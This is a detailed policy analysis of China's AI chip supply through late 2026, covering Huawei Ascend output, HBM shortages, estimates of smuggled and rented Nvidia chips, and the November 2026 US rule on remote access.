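Huawei's long-term plan is to fit more transistors into the same area by stacking them, without finer printing. Its LogicFolding technique divides a processor between two layers of silicon and bonds them face to face, which also shortens the distance signals travel. Huawei is starting with phones. According to Huawei figures reported by Epoch AI, the first folded phone processor has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre, uses 41 percent less power and has a 13 percent higher peak speed.

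The plan suits China because Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging, and the United States doesn't control most of the machines that bond the layers.

AI chips are much harder to fold into two stacked layers than phone chips. Epoch calculates that if 70 percent of small phone dies work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would, and about 1 percent of stacks made from two of the larger dies would work. A factory can avoid much of this loss by testing dies first and bonding only the good ones, but hundreds of watts of heat must still be removed from the stack. Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend until 2030, while Epoch expects Nvidia to stack layers with much finer transistors in 2028.

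### Running models and training them

The gap between Chinese and American chips is smaller for running models than for training them. To answer a question, a model first reads the prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to fetch much of the model from memory again, so memory bandwidth limits how fast the model can write. Nvidia's B300 can do almost seven times as many 4-bit calculations a second as the Ascend 950, but it has only twice the memory bandwidth of the best version of the Ascend 950.

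Huawei sells the same processor in two versions to save its scarce HBM for the work that needs it. The 950PR is for reading prompts, and Epoch AI thinks it uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper, slower memory found in phones. The 950DT has HBM and is for writing answers and for training.

Epoch guessed that the 950DT would cost $20,000 and found that at that price it would offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a B300 at $40,000. But in September 2026 Reuters reported an indicated price above 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, which would give a Chinese buyer roughly half the bandwidth per dollar that Epoch estimated.

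Ascend chips have become useful enough to run DeepSeek's V4, but they are scarce. DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end compute was limiting how many requests its V4 Pro service could handle. It expected to cut the service's price sharply once large numbers of Ascend 950 systems arrived, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026).

TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek wanted at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a new data centre, and CBINEWS said they would mainly run models. The 160,000 chips would have about 29 percent of the TPP of Colossus as it stood at the end of 2025, but 48 percent of its memory bandwidth. Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* describes the planned site as gigawatt-scale. A gigawatt would provide over 6 kilowatts per chip, several times what each is likely to need,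 so DeepSeek presumably intends to add more chips.

#### Why training is harder

A developer can run a model on many separate groups of chips, and a fault in one group affects only the users that group is serving. In training, a single slow or faulty chip can hold up thousands of others. Training also requires software that works well for every operation the developer wants to try, and Huawei's CANN is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

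DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascends. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and Epoch AI says DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also blame Huawei's chips for delaying DeepSeek's next model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* examined 130 language models in its data on China from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90 percent of them on Western hardware. Most of those models date from before the controls or soon after, so the figure reflects developers' habits more than what Ascends can do now.

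Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips run popular models and are beginning to power training runs. Triolo told AI Proem that the delivery company Meituan appeared to have a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Ascend chips, but he did not make clear whether Meituan had trained the model on those chips or only run it on them.

If Meituan did train on them, 50,000 chips would be plenty. At 60 percent of an H100's performance each, 50,000 910Cs could in principle repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about four days instead of 57. The run would take about eight days if they had to do without V3's 8-bit arithmetic, which the 910C does not support directly. R2 therefore probably failed more because of software and reliability problems, which Huawei can fix with practice, than because China had too few chips for one run.

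In 2025, companies hosting AI services told Triolo that officials were telling them to use Huawei's hardware and that it was hard to work with. A year later, he thought Huawei was closing the gap with Nvidia. Huawei's 950 chip has hardware support for the style of programming that CUDA uses, and DeepSeek's engineers, who are used to programming chips directly, have been helping to improve Huawei's software. He expected Chinese companies to end up using Huawei chips to run models and Nvidia chips for much of the training, partly by renting chips abroad.

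That division would let China replace foreign chips for most of its AI work, at least by volume. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated from the models China trains and serves that it needs at least the combined performance of 558,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with only about 128,000 for training. Assuming that chips are busy 20 percent of the time overall raises the total to 2.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk count of China's supply was nearly the same. This gives the estimate some support, but the agreement depends heavily on the 20 percent assumption, since 40 percent would halve the total.

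Training still matters more than one would expect from its share of the chips, because a country that can't train a leading model has to wait for someone else to release one.

### The count in late 2026

Epoch AI made the most detailed estimate for 2026, by adding up Huawei's sources of memory. It expects about 1.5 million Ascend chips, close to the number Huawei was planning to ship, according to The Wall Street Journal. The last column applies Epoch's performance ratios to its chip counts.

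| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's is just under 4 percent of that, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range. Chips with Chinese HBM make up about a seventh of Huawei's total, and chips with foreign HBM make up more than two fifths. The smuggled amounts are the least reliable figures in the table because Epoch inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

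Huawei's revenue forecast offers a rough check on Epoch's estimate. Wu's *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026* reported for the Financial Times that the company expected about $12 billion from AI chips, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. At the prices Reuters gives for the start of the year, the 950PRs and 910Cs in Epoch's estimate would bring in about $12.5 billion. That leaves no revenue for the 950DTs, but Huawei was not due to release those until the last quarter. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* cites Bloomberg's sources, who said memory shortages could limit 950DT production in 2026 to the low hundreds of thousands. This is consistent with Epoch's estimate of 320,000.

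#### Which forecasts were wrong

| Forecast | Number of chips | Epoch's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 2025 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| McGuire, 2025, median case | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| McGuire, 2025, high case | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, 2025 | 805,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei's plan as reported in 2025, for 2026 | 600,000 | 1.5 million |
| McGuire, 2026, median case | 1 million | 1.5 million |
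| McGuire, 2026, high case | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| SemiAnalysis, 2026, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 240,000 |
| AI Frontiers, 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 600,000 | 240,000 |

The Commerce Department's figure for 2025 was far too low if Epoch and SemiAnalysis are right. Their estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's data on memory production. Part of the difference may be that the department counted only chips with processors made in China. But a policy that allows sales of American chips to China based on how many chips China already has needs a count of all those chips, including any with processors made elsewhere.

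Most forecasts for 2026 were also too low, mainly because analysts considered HBM indispensable. Patel and colleagues had judged slower memory unsuitable for running leading models at large scale. Huawei found a use for it by building a chip just for reading prompts, and such chips make up half of Huawei's output in 2026. This is good evidence for the substitution view, because a buyer short of one component redesigned its product to need less of it.

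McGuire's forecast of Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's was more accurate than his forecasts of Huawei's output. His high case put the share at 4 percent in 2026, and Epoch's estimate is just below that. Huawei made more chips than he forecast in his median case, but half of them were the weaker 950PR, and Nvidia kept growing.

Some optimistic forecasts about China also failed. RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025) predicted that SMIC's growth would mean "millions of accelerators a year" and that China would make its own HBM in time for the next Ascends. SMIC may well have had the wafers, but the HBM came late. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* described CXMT's plan to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026, and Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had missed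 its target of the first half of the year. By September, CXMT was making the newer HBM3E on a small scale and planned a large expansion in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026).

As late as 25 November, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own brand without saying who made it. Even Epoch's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high.

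Market shares are a poor guide to how many chips China can make, since Huawei's share can rise just because Nvidia sells less, as Schneider showed. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expected the two companies to dominate AI server sales in China, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* relays an even bolder forecast. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu said in September that Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China.

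#### What share of the denied chips China replaced

Epoch estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of China's production of AI compute, so all Chinese designers together would make roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Based on rated performance, that would meet about 55 percent of Chinese demand, which the Institute for Progress estimates to be at least 2 million H200-class chips a year. The 910C delivers only about three quarters of the performance its TPP suggests, and if that is typical of Chinese chips, the share falls to about 40 percent.

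That estimate is probably still too high, because Chinese demand has kept growing and companies would have bought some of the domestic chips anyway. If all Chinese designers depend on foreign memory as much as Huawei does, then without it they would have replaced less than a quarter of what China was denied. Even a quarter, though, is much more than the 4 percent that supporters of restriction usually quote. China has made up a substantial part of the loss but remains very far behind Nvidia.

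#### Memory after the stockpile

Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, after which Huawei would depend on Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM and slower memory. Epoch thinks that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would not reach about a million H100-equivalents a year until 2028, a rate only slightly above its total output in 2026.

The shortage was already affecting buyers in the autumn. Reuters reported that Huawei had raised the indicated price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, and that chipmakers were paying several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market. The older 910C cost over 110,000 yuan, up from about 90,000 in January, although chips normally get cheaper with age. Huawei would need more than a year to deliver DeepSeek's 160,000 chips.

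In early December, Huawei presented the 960DT, the training version of its next chip, to prospective customers and asked them to supply their own HBM, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). In February 2027, Huawei's researchers are due to describe a custom memory with a connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard type. If Huawei can make this memory in quantity, the forecasts based on CXMT's ordinary HBM will be too low.

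## Smuggled and rented American chips, 2024 to October 2026

Chinese developers have more computing power than chips made in China provide, because many also use Nvidia chips that the United States does not let them buy. Smugglers have brought some of these chips into China, and Chinese companies rent others in data centres abroad. Smuggling breaks American law, while renting was mostly legal until November 2026.

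### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody keeps a count of smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that journalists and prosecutors have found. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that about 140,000 banned AI chips reached China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

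They modelled two kinds of trade, one with many small sellers and one with a few large buyers, and ran simulations that drew each uncertain number at random. For the small sellers, they multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sold. They estimated about 70 vendors, with a range of 38 to 150, from news reports and their own search of Chinese online marketplaces. Sales per vendor were much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which reuses this part of the model, gives a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, which gives 120,000 chips a year. The figure for sales per vendor could be almost eight times too high or too low.

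In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist had expected much less smuggling. They gave a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, from chips leaving legal supply chains (a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents) and from chips on sale in China (a median of 700,000). The two estimates should roughly agree, since every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and reach a buyer. Combining them, Epoch estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power in the country.

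The weakest number in that calculation is the share of smuggling that anyone detects. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch assumed that journalists and investigators had found about a quarter of the total, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every alleged chip had arrived, the total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 3 million at 10 percent.

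Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers supplied China with 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 alone. Huawei made about 800,000 chips that year, and even if all of them were 910Cs, they would equal only about 480,000 H100s. By these estimates, smugglers supplied China with at least about as much computing power in 2025 as Huawei did.

### The trade statistics

The largest estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, where Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in December, in *No Red Flags*, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. SemiAnalysis tracks chips leaving factories and the data centres that install them, and it can't find enough data centres outside China to hold all the chips. Much of its data is private, but Nanos and colleagues illustrated the argument with public trade statistics.

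Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

By itself, that gap is weak evidence of smuggling, because the customs category also includes ordinary servers, which companies may legally sell to China. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge this. The gap may also include some licensed H200s, which travelled from Taiwan to China through the United States.

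They therefore also looked at prices. The shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, about the price of a server with eight Nvidia AI chips. The average jumped in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less, so the price is much better evidence than the gap. It is still not conclusive, because a customs "unit" might sometimes be a whole rack of ordinary machines.

Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy about 220,000 chips. At about 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and the rest of the data centre, they would draw 0.44 gigawatts, less than a third of the SemiAnalysis total. The rest must come from earlier years and from trade that SemiAnalysis sees in its private data. SemiAnalysis believes re-exports from the United States are the largest source.

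Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted the 1.5 gigawatts to as many as 1.5 million chips, which allows only 1 kilowatt per chip. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the total would be 750,000. Epoch estimated 466,000 chips by the end of 2025, and another year at the 2025 rate would bring that to about 750,000. Epoch's estimate is therefore compatible with SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts if SemiAnalysis is counting all the power a data centre uses.

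| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (466,000 chips) | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents |
| Nanos and colleagues | Through late 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts (roughly 750,000 to 1.5 million chips) | None given |

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Isabel Juniewicz for Epoch AI, makes a narrower comparison. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $50,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference equals about 64,000 chips. This comparison has the same weakness, because it also covers all kinds of servers.

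### Prosecutions and documented cases

In March 2026, in the largest American case, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. One of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). According to Epoch, prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, but they appear to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

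Other cases are smaller. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California company owner. Singapore arrested three people in January 2025 over servers worth $390 million.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, accounts for about 111,000 of the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch's list of alleged cases, but its case is disputed. In late 2025, at the US government's request, Nvidia audited the company, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch's model allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips reached China.

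Open records directly document very few chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth a total of $13.4 million. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so it says the true volume is almost certainly higher. But estimates of several hundred thousand chips are still mostly extrapolation.

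American investigators were unsure of the scale of smuggling. In 2025 Bloomberg asked people familiar with US investigations about Chinese plans to install 115,000 Nvidia chips at a site in Xinjiang. These people believed there were banned chips in China but knew of no network that could bring 100,000 to one place, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*. Nvidia told Bloomberg that the size and complexity of data centres make smuggling extremely difficult. Both statements are evidence against very large secret clusters, but the same number of chips could be spread over many smaller ones.

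### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could use much of the same hardware legally by renting it. Export controls applied to the chips themselves, and BIS had long held that selling computing time over the internet was not an export. Renting was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*).

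Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* described ByteDance's access to chips abroad as "unfettered", and counted about 3 gigawatts of data centres under construction in Malaysia alone. Not all of that was for Chinese customers. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes American and Chinese companies both investing billions of dollars there.

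ByteDance also rented more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200s in Norway from the British company Nscale (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). That contract gave it more than twice the computing power of the cluster DeepSeek trained V3 on. Nscale had about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). One of those deals lets Tencent use 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia, which can do the work of about 25,000 Ascend 910Cs.

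Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. If smuggled chips are still about a third of the hardware inside China, as Epoch estimated for the end of 2025, then rented chips must supply nearly as much computing power as smuggled ones.

Heim and others preferred renting to selling because the owner keeps the hardware and can cut off the service. Renting also keeps Chinese engineers working in CUDA, which was the aim of the H200 sales, without China acquiring the chips.

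Cutting off a customer that rents chips prevents it from training its next model, but it may already have copied the last one home. Chip owners that depend heavily on one customer are also unlikely to cut it off unless a government makes them. Morales reports that a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral.

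Members of Congress from both parties saw renting chips as a gap in the rules. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, said China should not be able to get around the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy" (Prokerala, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said in a November press release that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

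Renting also makes smuggling harder to measure. In November 2026, researchers found signs that Chinese AI models had used Blackwell chips, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Researchers cannot tell from such signs alone whether a developer used smuggled chips in China or rented ones in Malaysia.

### What demand for forbidden chips reveals

People who expect chip restrictions to fail see the smuggling and renting as confirmation. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that controls may work for chipmaking machines, which are heavy, hard to install and often made in small lots, but that some chips will always get through because they are small and made by the millions.

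That is a good argument against relying on chip controls, but it gives little support to the substitution view, because these buyers took legal risks or sent their data abroad to keep using Nvidia chips rather than switch to another supplier's. Their behaviour so far is not evidence that they could manage without American chips if the United States closed both routes.

Supporters of restriction draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Grunewald and Fist argue that companies smuggle American chips because they are faster, more plentiful and easier to program than Chinese ones. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that the reports of smuggling and loopholes showed that the United States needed stronger rules and tighter enforcement.

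Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled Nvidia chips cost little more in 2024 than legal chips in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch lists one shipment bought for $180 million and resold for $230 million, a markup of 28 percent, though the price of another doubled. Buyers evidently wanted the chips, so prices would probably have been higher if enforcement had kept them scarce or sellers had faced a serious risk of getting caught.

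By October 2026 the price was much higher. An eight-chip H200 server sold unofficially for over 6 million yuan, or about 750,000 yuan per chip. Huawei's 910C cost about 110,000 yuan and has about 60 percent of the H200's processing performance, so buyers were paying about four times as much for Nvidia chips as the roughly 183,000 yuan that the same amount of processing cost from Huawei. The H200 price includes the rest of the server, and the H200 has faster memory, but neither is likely to explain a difference that large.

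Some of the premium probably reflects Huawei's waiting list. A developer facing a year's wait for Ascends may pay a lot for a chip available now, even if an Ascend would meet its needs. That still supports the claim that Chinese supply fell short in 2026, but it implies that the premium would shrink if Huawei could make more chips. The price also reflects only buyers who particularly want Nvidia, since companies satisfied with Ascends don't bid for smuggled H200s. The premium is therefore weak evidence of how many satisfied companies there are.

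### When one route closes

Enforcement works less well if buyers can switch to another route. The best evidence that they do comes from the three months after the United States stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025. Smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips during that time, the Financial Times found. These included B200s and other chips far more capable than the H20, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

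Epoch converts that $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. At the projected rate of a million a year, Nvidia would have sold about 250,000 H20s in the same three months, with the combined TPP of about 37,000 H100s. The smuggled chips therefore had slightly more processing power than the H20s that China lost. They replaced much less of the lost inference capacity, because even if all 24,000 had been B200s, they would have had less than a fifth of the H20s' combined memory bandwidth.

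The H20 ban did not cause all of this smuggling. Epoch's estimate for 2024, when the H20 was still legal, averages about 40,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. But Epoch reports that demand on the grey market seemed to fall when Washington lifted the ban in July, which suggests that some buyers had turned to smuggled chips because of the ban.

The United States also has a reason to act against smuggling before renting, or against both together. If it ends the rental of 100,000 chips to Chinese companies and smugglers replace half of them, China has 50,000 fewer chips to use, but the other 50,000 are now inside China, where nobody can switch them off. If it instead stops 100,000 chips from being smuggled and Chinese companies rent half that number abroad, China loses just as many, but the owners can still cut off access to the rented chips. Smugglers might not manage to replace half of a large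 rented cluster, though, if the investigators were right about how hard it is to bring 100,000 chips to one site.

### Proposed remedies

#### Location verification

Grunewald and Fist want chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is outside China. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China. A slow answer is inconclusive because the network may be busy, so the designers would need servers in many places. They could add the feature to existing chips with a software update. It would reveal only a chip's rough location.

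Members of both parties introduced a bill in May 2025 that would make this compulsory within six months. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the London security institute BISI, expects the industry to resist because of the cost and complexity, and expects smugglers to adapt. Someone who already has smuggled chips has no reason to install the update. Regular checks would still show Nvidia which chips had stopped responding and who had bought them.

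The feature could also make legal sales to China harder. Chinese officials already suspected the H20 of containing a tracking function, and a compulsory one would confirm their suspicions. Location checks also cannot stop renting, because a chip can correctly report its location as Malaysia while training a model for a company in Beijing.

#### More staff for BIS

In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Its enforcement budget was about $55 million, and Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers could spend more than fifteen times as much on their operations. Grunewald and Fist supported a White House request to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million, and calculated that fines on 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would cover the increase.

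But BIS would have to collect those fines, and many of the companies involved are outside the United States. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also limit what BIS can investigate inside China, no matter how many officers it has.

#### Rewards for whistleblowers

A Senate bill from April 2025 would pay people who report export violations. Grunewald and Fist recommend copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty and has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. They also recommend letting foreigners claim rewards, because most violations probably happen abroad, where BIS has few staff.

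Large rewards for reporting violations could bring BIS too many trivial reports, so the proposal would exclude violations worth less than $1 million. Slow reviews have weakened similar programs, so this one would also need more staff. People in China would take a serious personal risk by reporting to the American government, whatever the reward.

#### The Remote Access Security Act

This bill would extend export-control law to remote use, so BIS could require a licence before a Chinese company rents a controlled chip abroad. The House passed it in January 2026, and Nanos and colleagues still listed it among forthcoming legislation in December.

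Opponents can argue that restricting rentals gives up the advantages Heim saw in them. A Chinese company that loses its rented chips may turn to smugglers or order from Huawei, and the United States would have less influence over the company either way. Huawei had no chips to spare in 2026, so smuggling was the larger risk for the time being.

Gottheimer and Moolenaar proposed a milder bill in June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, under which cloud companies could voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. It would keep renting legal but rely on companies to report their own customers, which for a company like Nscale could mean reporting the source of most of its revenue. BIS issued its own rule on remote access in November without waiting for either bill.

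## The November 2026 rule and where analysts now stand

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that for the first time limits how many American AI chips Chinese companies can rent abroad. The rule came during an uproar over Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive four days earlier and was back in the job within two weeks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just publicly complained that four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed while Commerce did not. Although BIS is part of Commerce, its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said that the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council had written the rule.

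### How Megaspeed got its chips

In October 2023 BIS began requiring licences for AI chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. McGuire (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that about three weeks later a newly formed company in Singapore took ownership of Megaspeed, and that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days after that. Megaspeed had no customers and had never run a data centre, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. But Alibaba promised to rent from it, lenders provided billions of dollars, and Megaspeed spent the money on Nvidia chips. The sellers did not apply for licences, because the buyer was formally Singaporean.

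Investigators have not established how many of those chips, if any, went on to China, and Megaspeed says it complies with American export rules. This made little difference to Alibaba, which could use the chips either way. The episode exposed the weakness of a control based on where the buyer is headquartered, because a company can cheaply set up a new headquarters elsewhere.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell list" in June 2025 while defending it in public, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress’s Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026). Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. McGuire thinks one of these customers may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Companies can sell to Aivres without a licence because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the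 United States.

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List on 23 November. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official quoted in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), thought the rule on renting would affect China much more than blacklisting one company.

### The licence for renting

BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing time is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule mostly keeps that position and controls the chips on their way to the data centre. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or passes one on abroad, needs a licence if they know that the data centre receiving it will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to a Chinese company. They also need one if the data centre's customer is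 from Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or has its ultimate parent in any of these places.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million TPP, summed across data centres linked to work as one. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster with 2.7 times the limit, and ByteDance's rented chips in Norway have more than five times the limit.

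A Chinese company that stayed just under the limit could still repeat V3's final training run in about five months. It could perhaps also rent up to the limit in each of several unconnected data centres. That would work well for inference but be of little use for a large training run, whose chips have to work together. The rule therefore most restricts large training runs, for which Chinese companies have the fewest alternatives.

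The requirement also applies after a chip is sold. A data centre in Norway that takes on a large Chinese customer two years after buying its chips needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". In early December most existing contracts could still run, and nobody yet knows what the customers will do when they lose their contracts.

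Two features make the rule milder than it first appears. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it will review applications case by case, so officials can approve as many as they like. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. This exemption matters a great deal to a company like ByteDance. The same chips can rank videos or train a language model, so restricting the exemption to recommender systems depends on the data centre knowing what its customer is running.

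### Five countries, chip factories and the diffusion rule

Sellers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without applying for licences, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. Microsoft would still need a licence to rent computing capacity of more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company.

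The Biden administration's diffusion rule had also favoured American cloud companies, but it capped how much of their computing power they could put in one country. The new rule has no caps. In most countries, including Poland, which the diffusion rule would have limited, buyers need a licence only if they belong to a Chinese company or rent computing power to one on a large scale. BIS threatens import restrictions and tougher licensing for countries that tolerate evasion, which gives governments a reason to police the data centres in their countries.

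The rule also addresses the method Huawei used to get dies from TSMC. Since January 2025, factories have had to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip. BIS has now removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is from a country that needs a licence to buy AI chips. McGuire says the Biden administration had already imposed such restrictions but officials were not fully enforcing them. According to McGuire, the change should stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC or Samsung.

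BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule eighteen months after announcing that it would, ending the rule's controls on model weights. Older licence requirements for the Gulf and other regions again have a firm legal basis, as does BIS's claim of jurisdiction over chips made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the agency took care to keep that claim.

### First effects and remaining gaps

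Companies went further than the rule required. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had reportedly paused loans for such projects.

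Some of this may be a pause while lawyers read the rule. If it lasts, American sellers will be refusing many customers who have nothing to do with China, which causes the resentment that opponents of the diffusion rule warned about. A Malaysian company that cannot get the servers it ordered has a better reason to approach Huawei than it had in May 2025, though Huawei still has few chips to sell.

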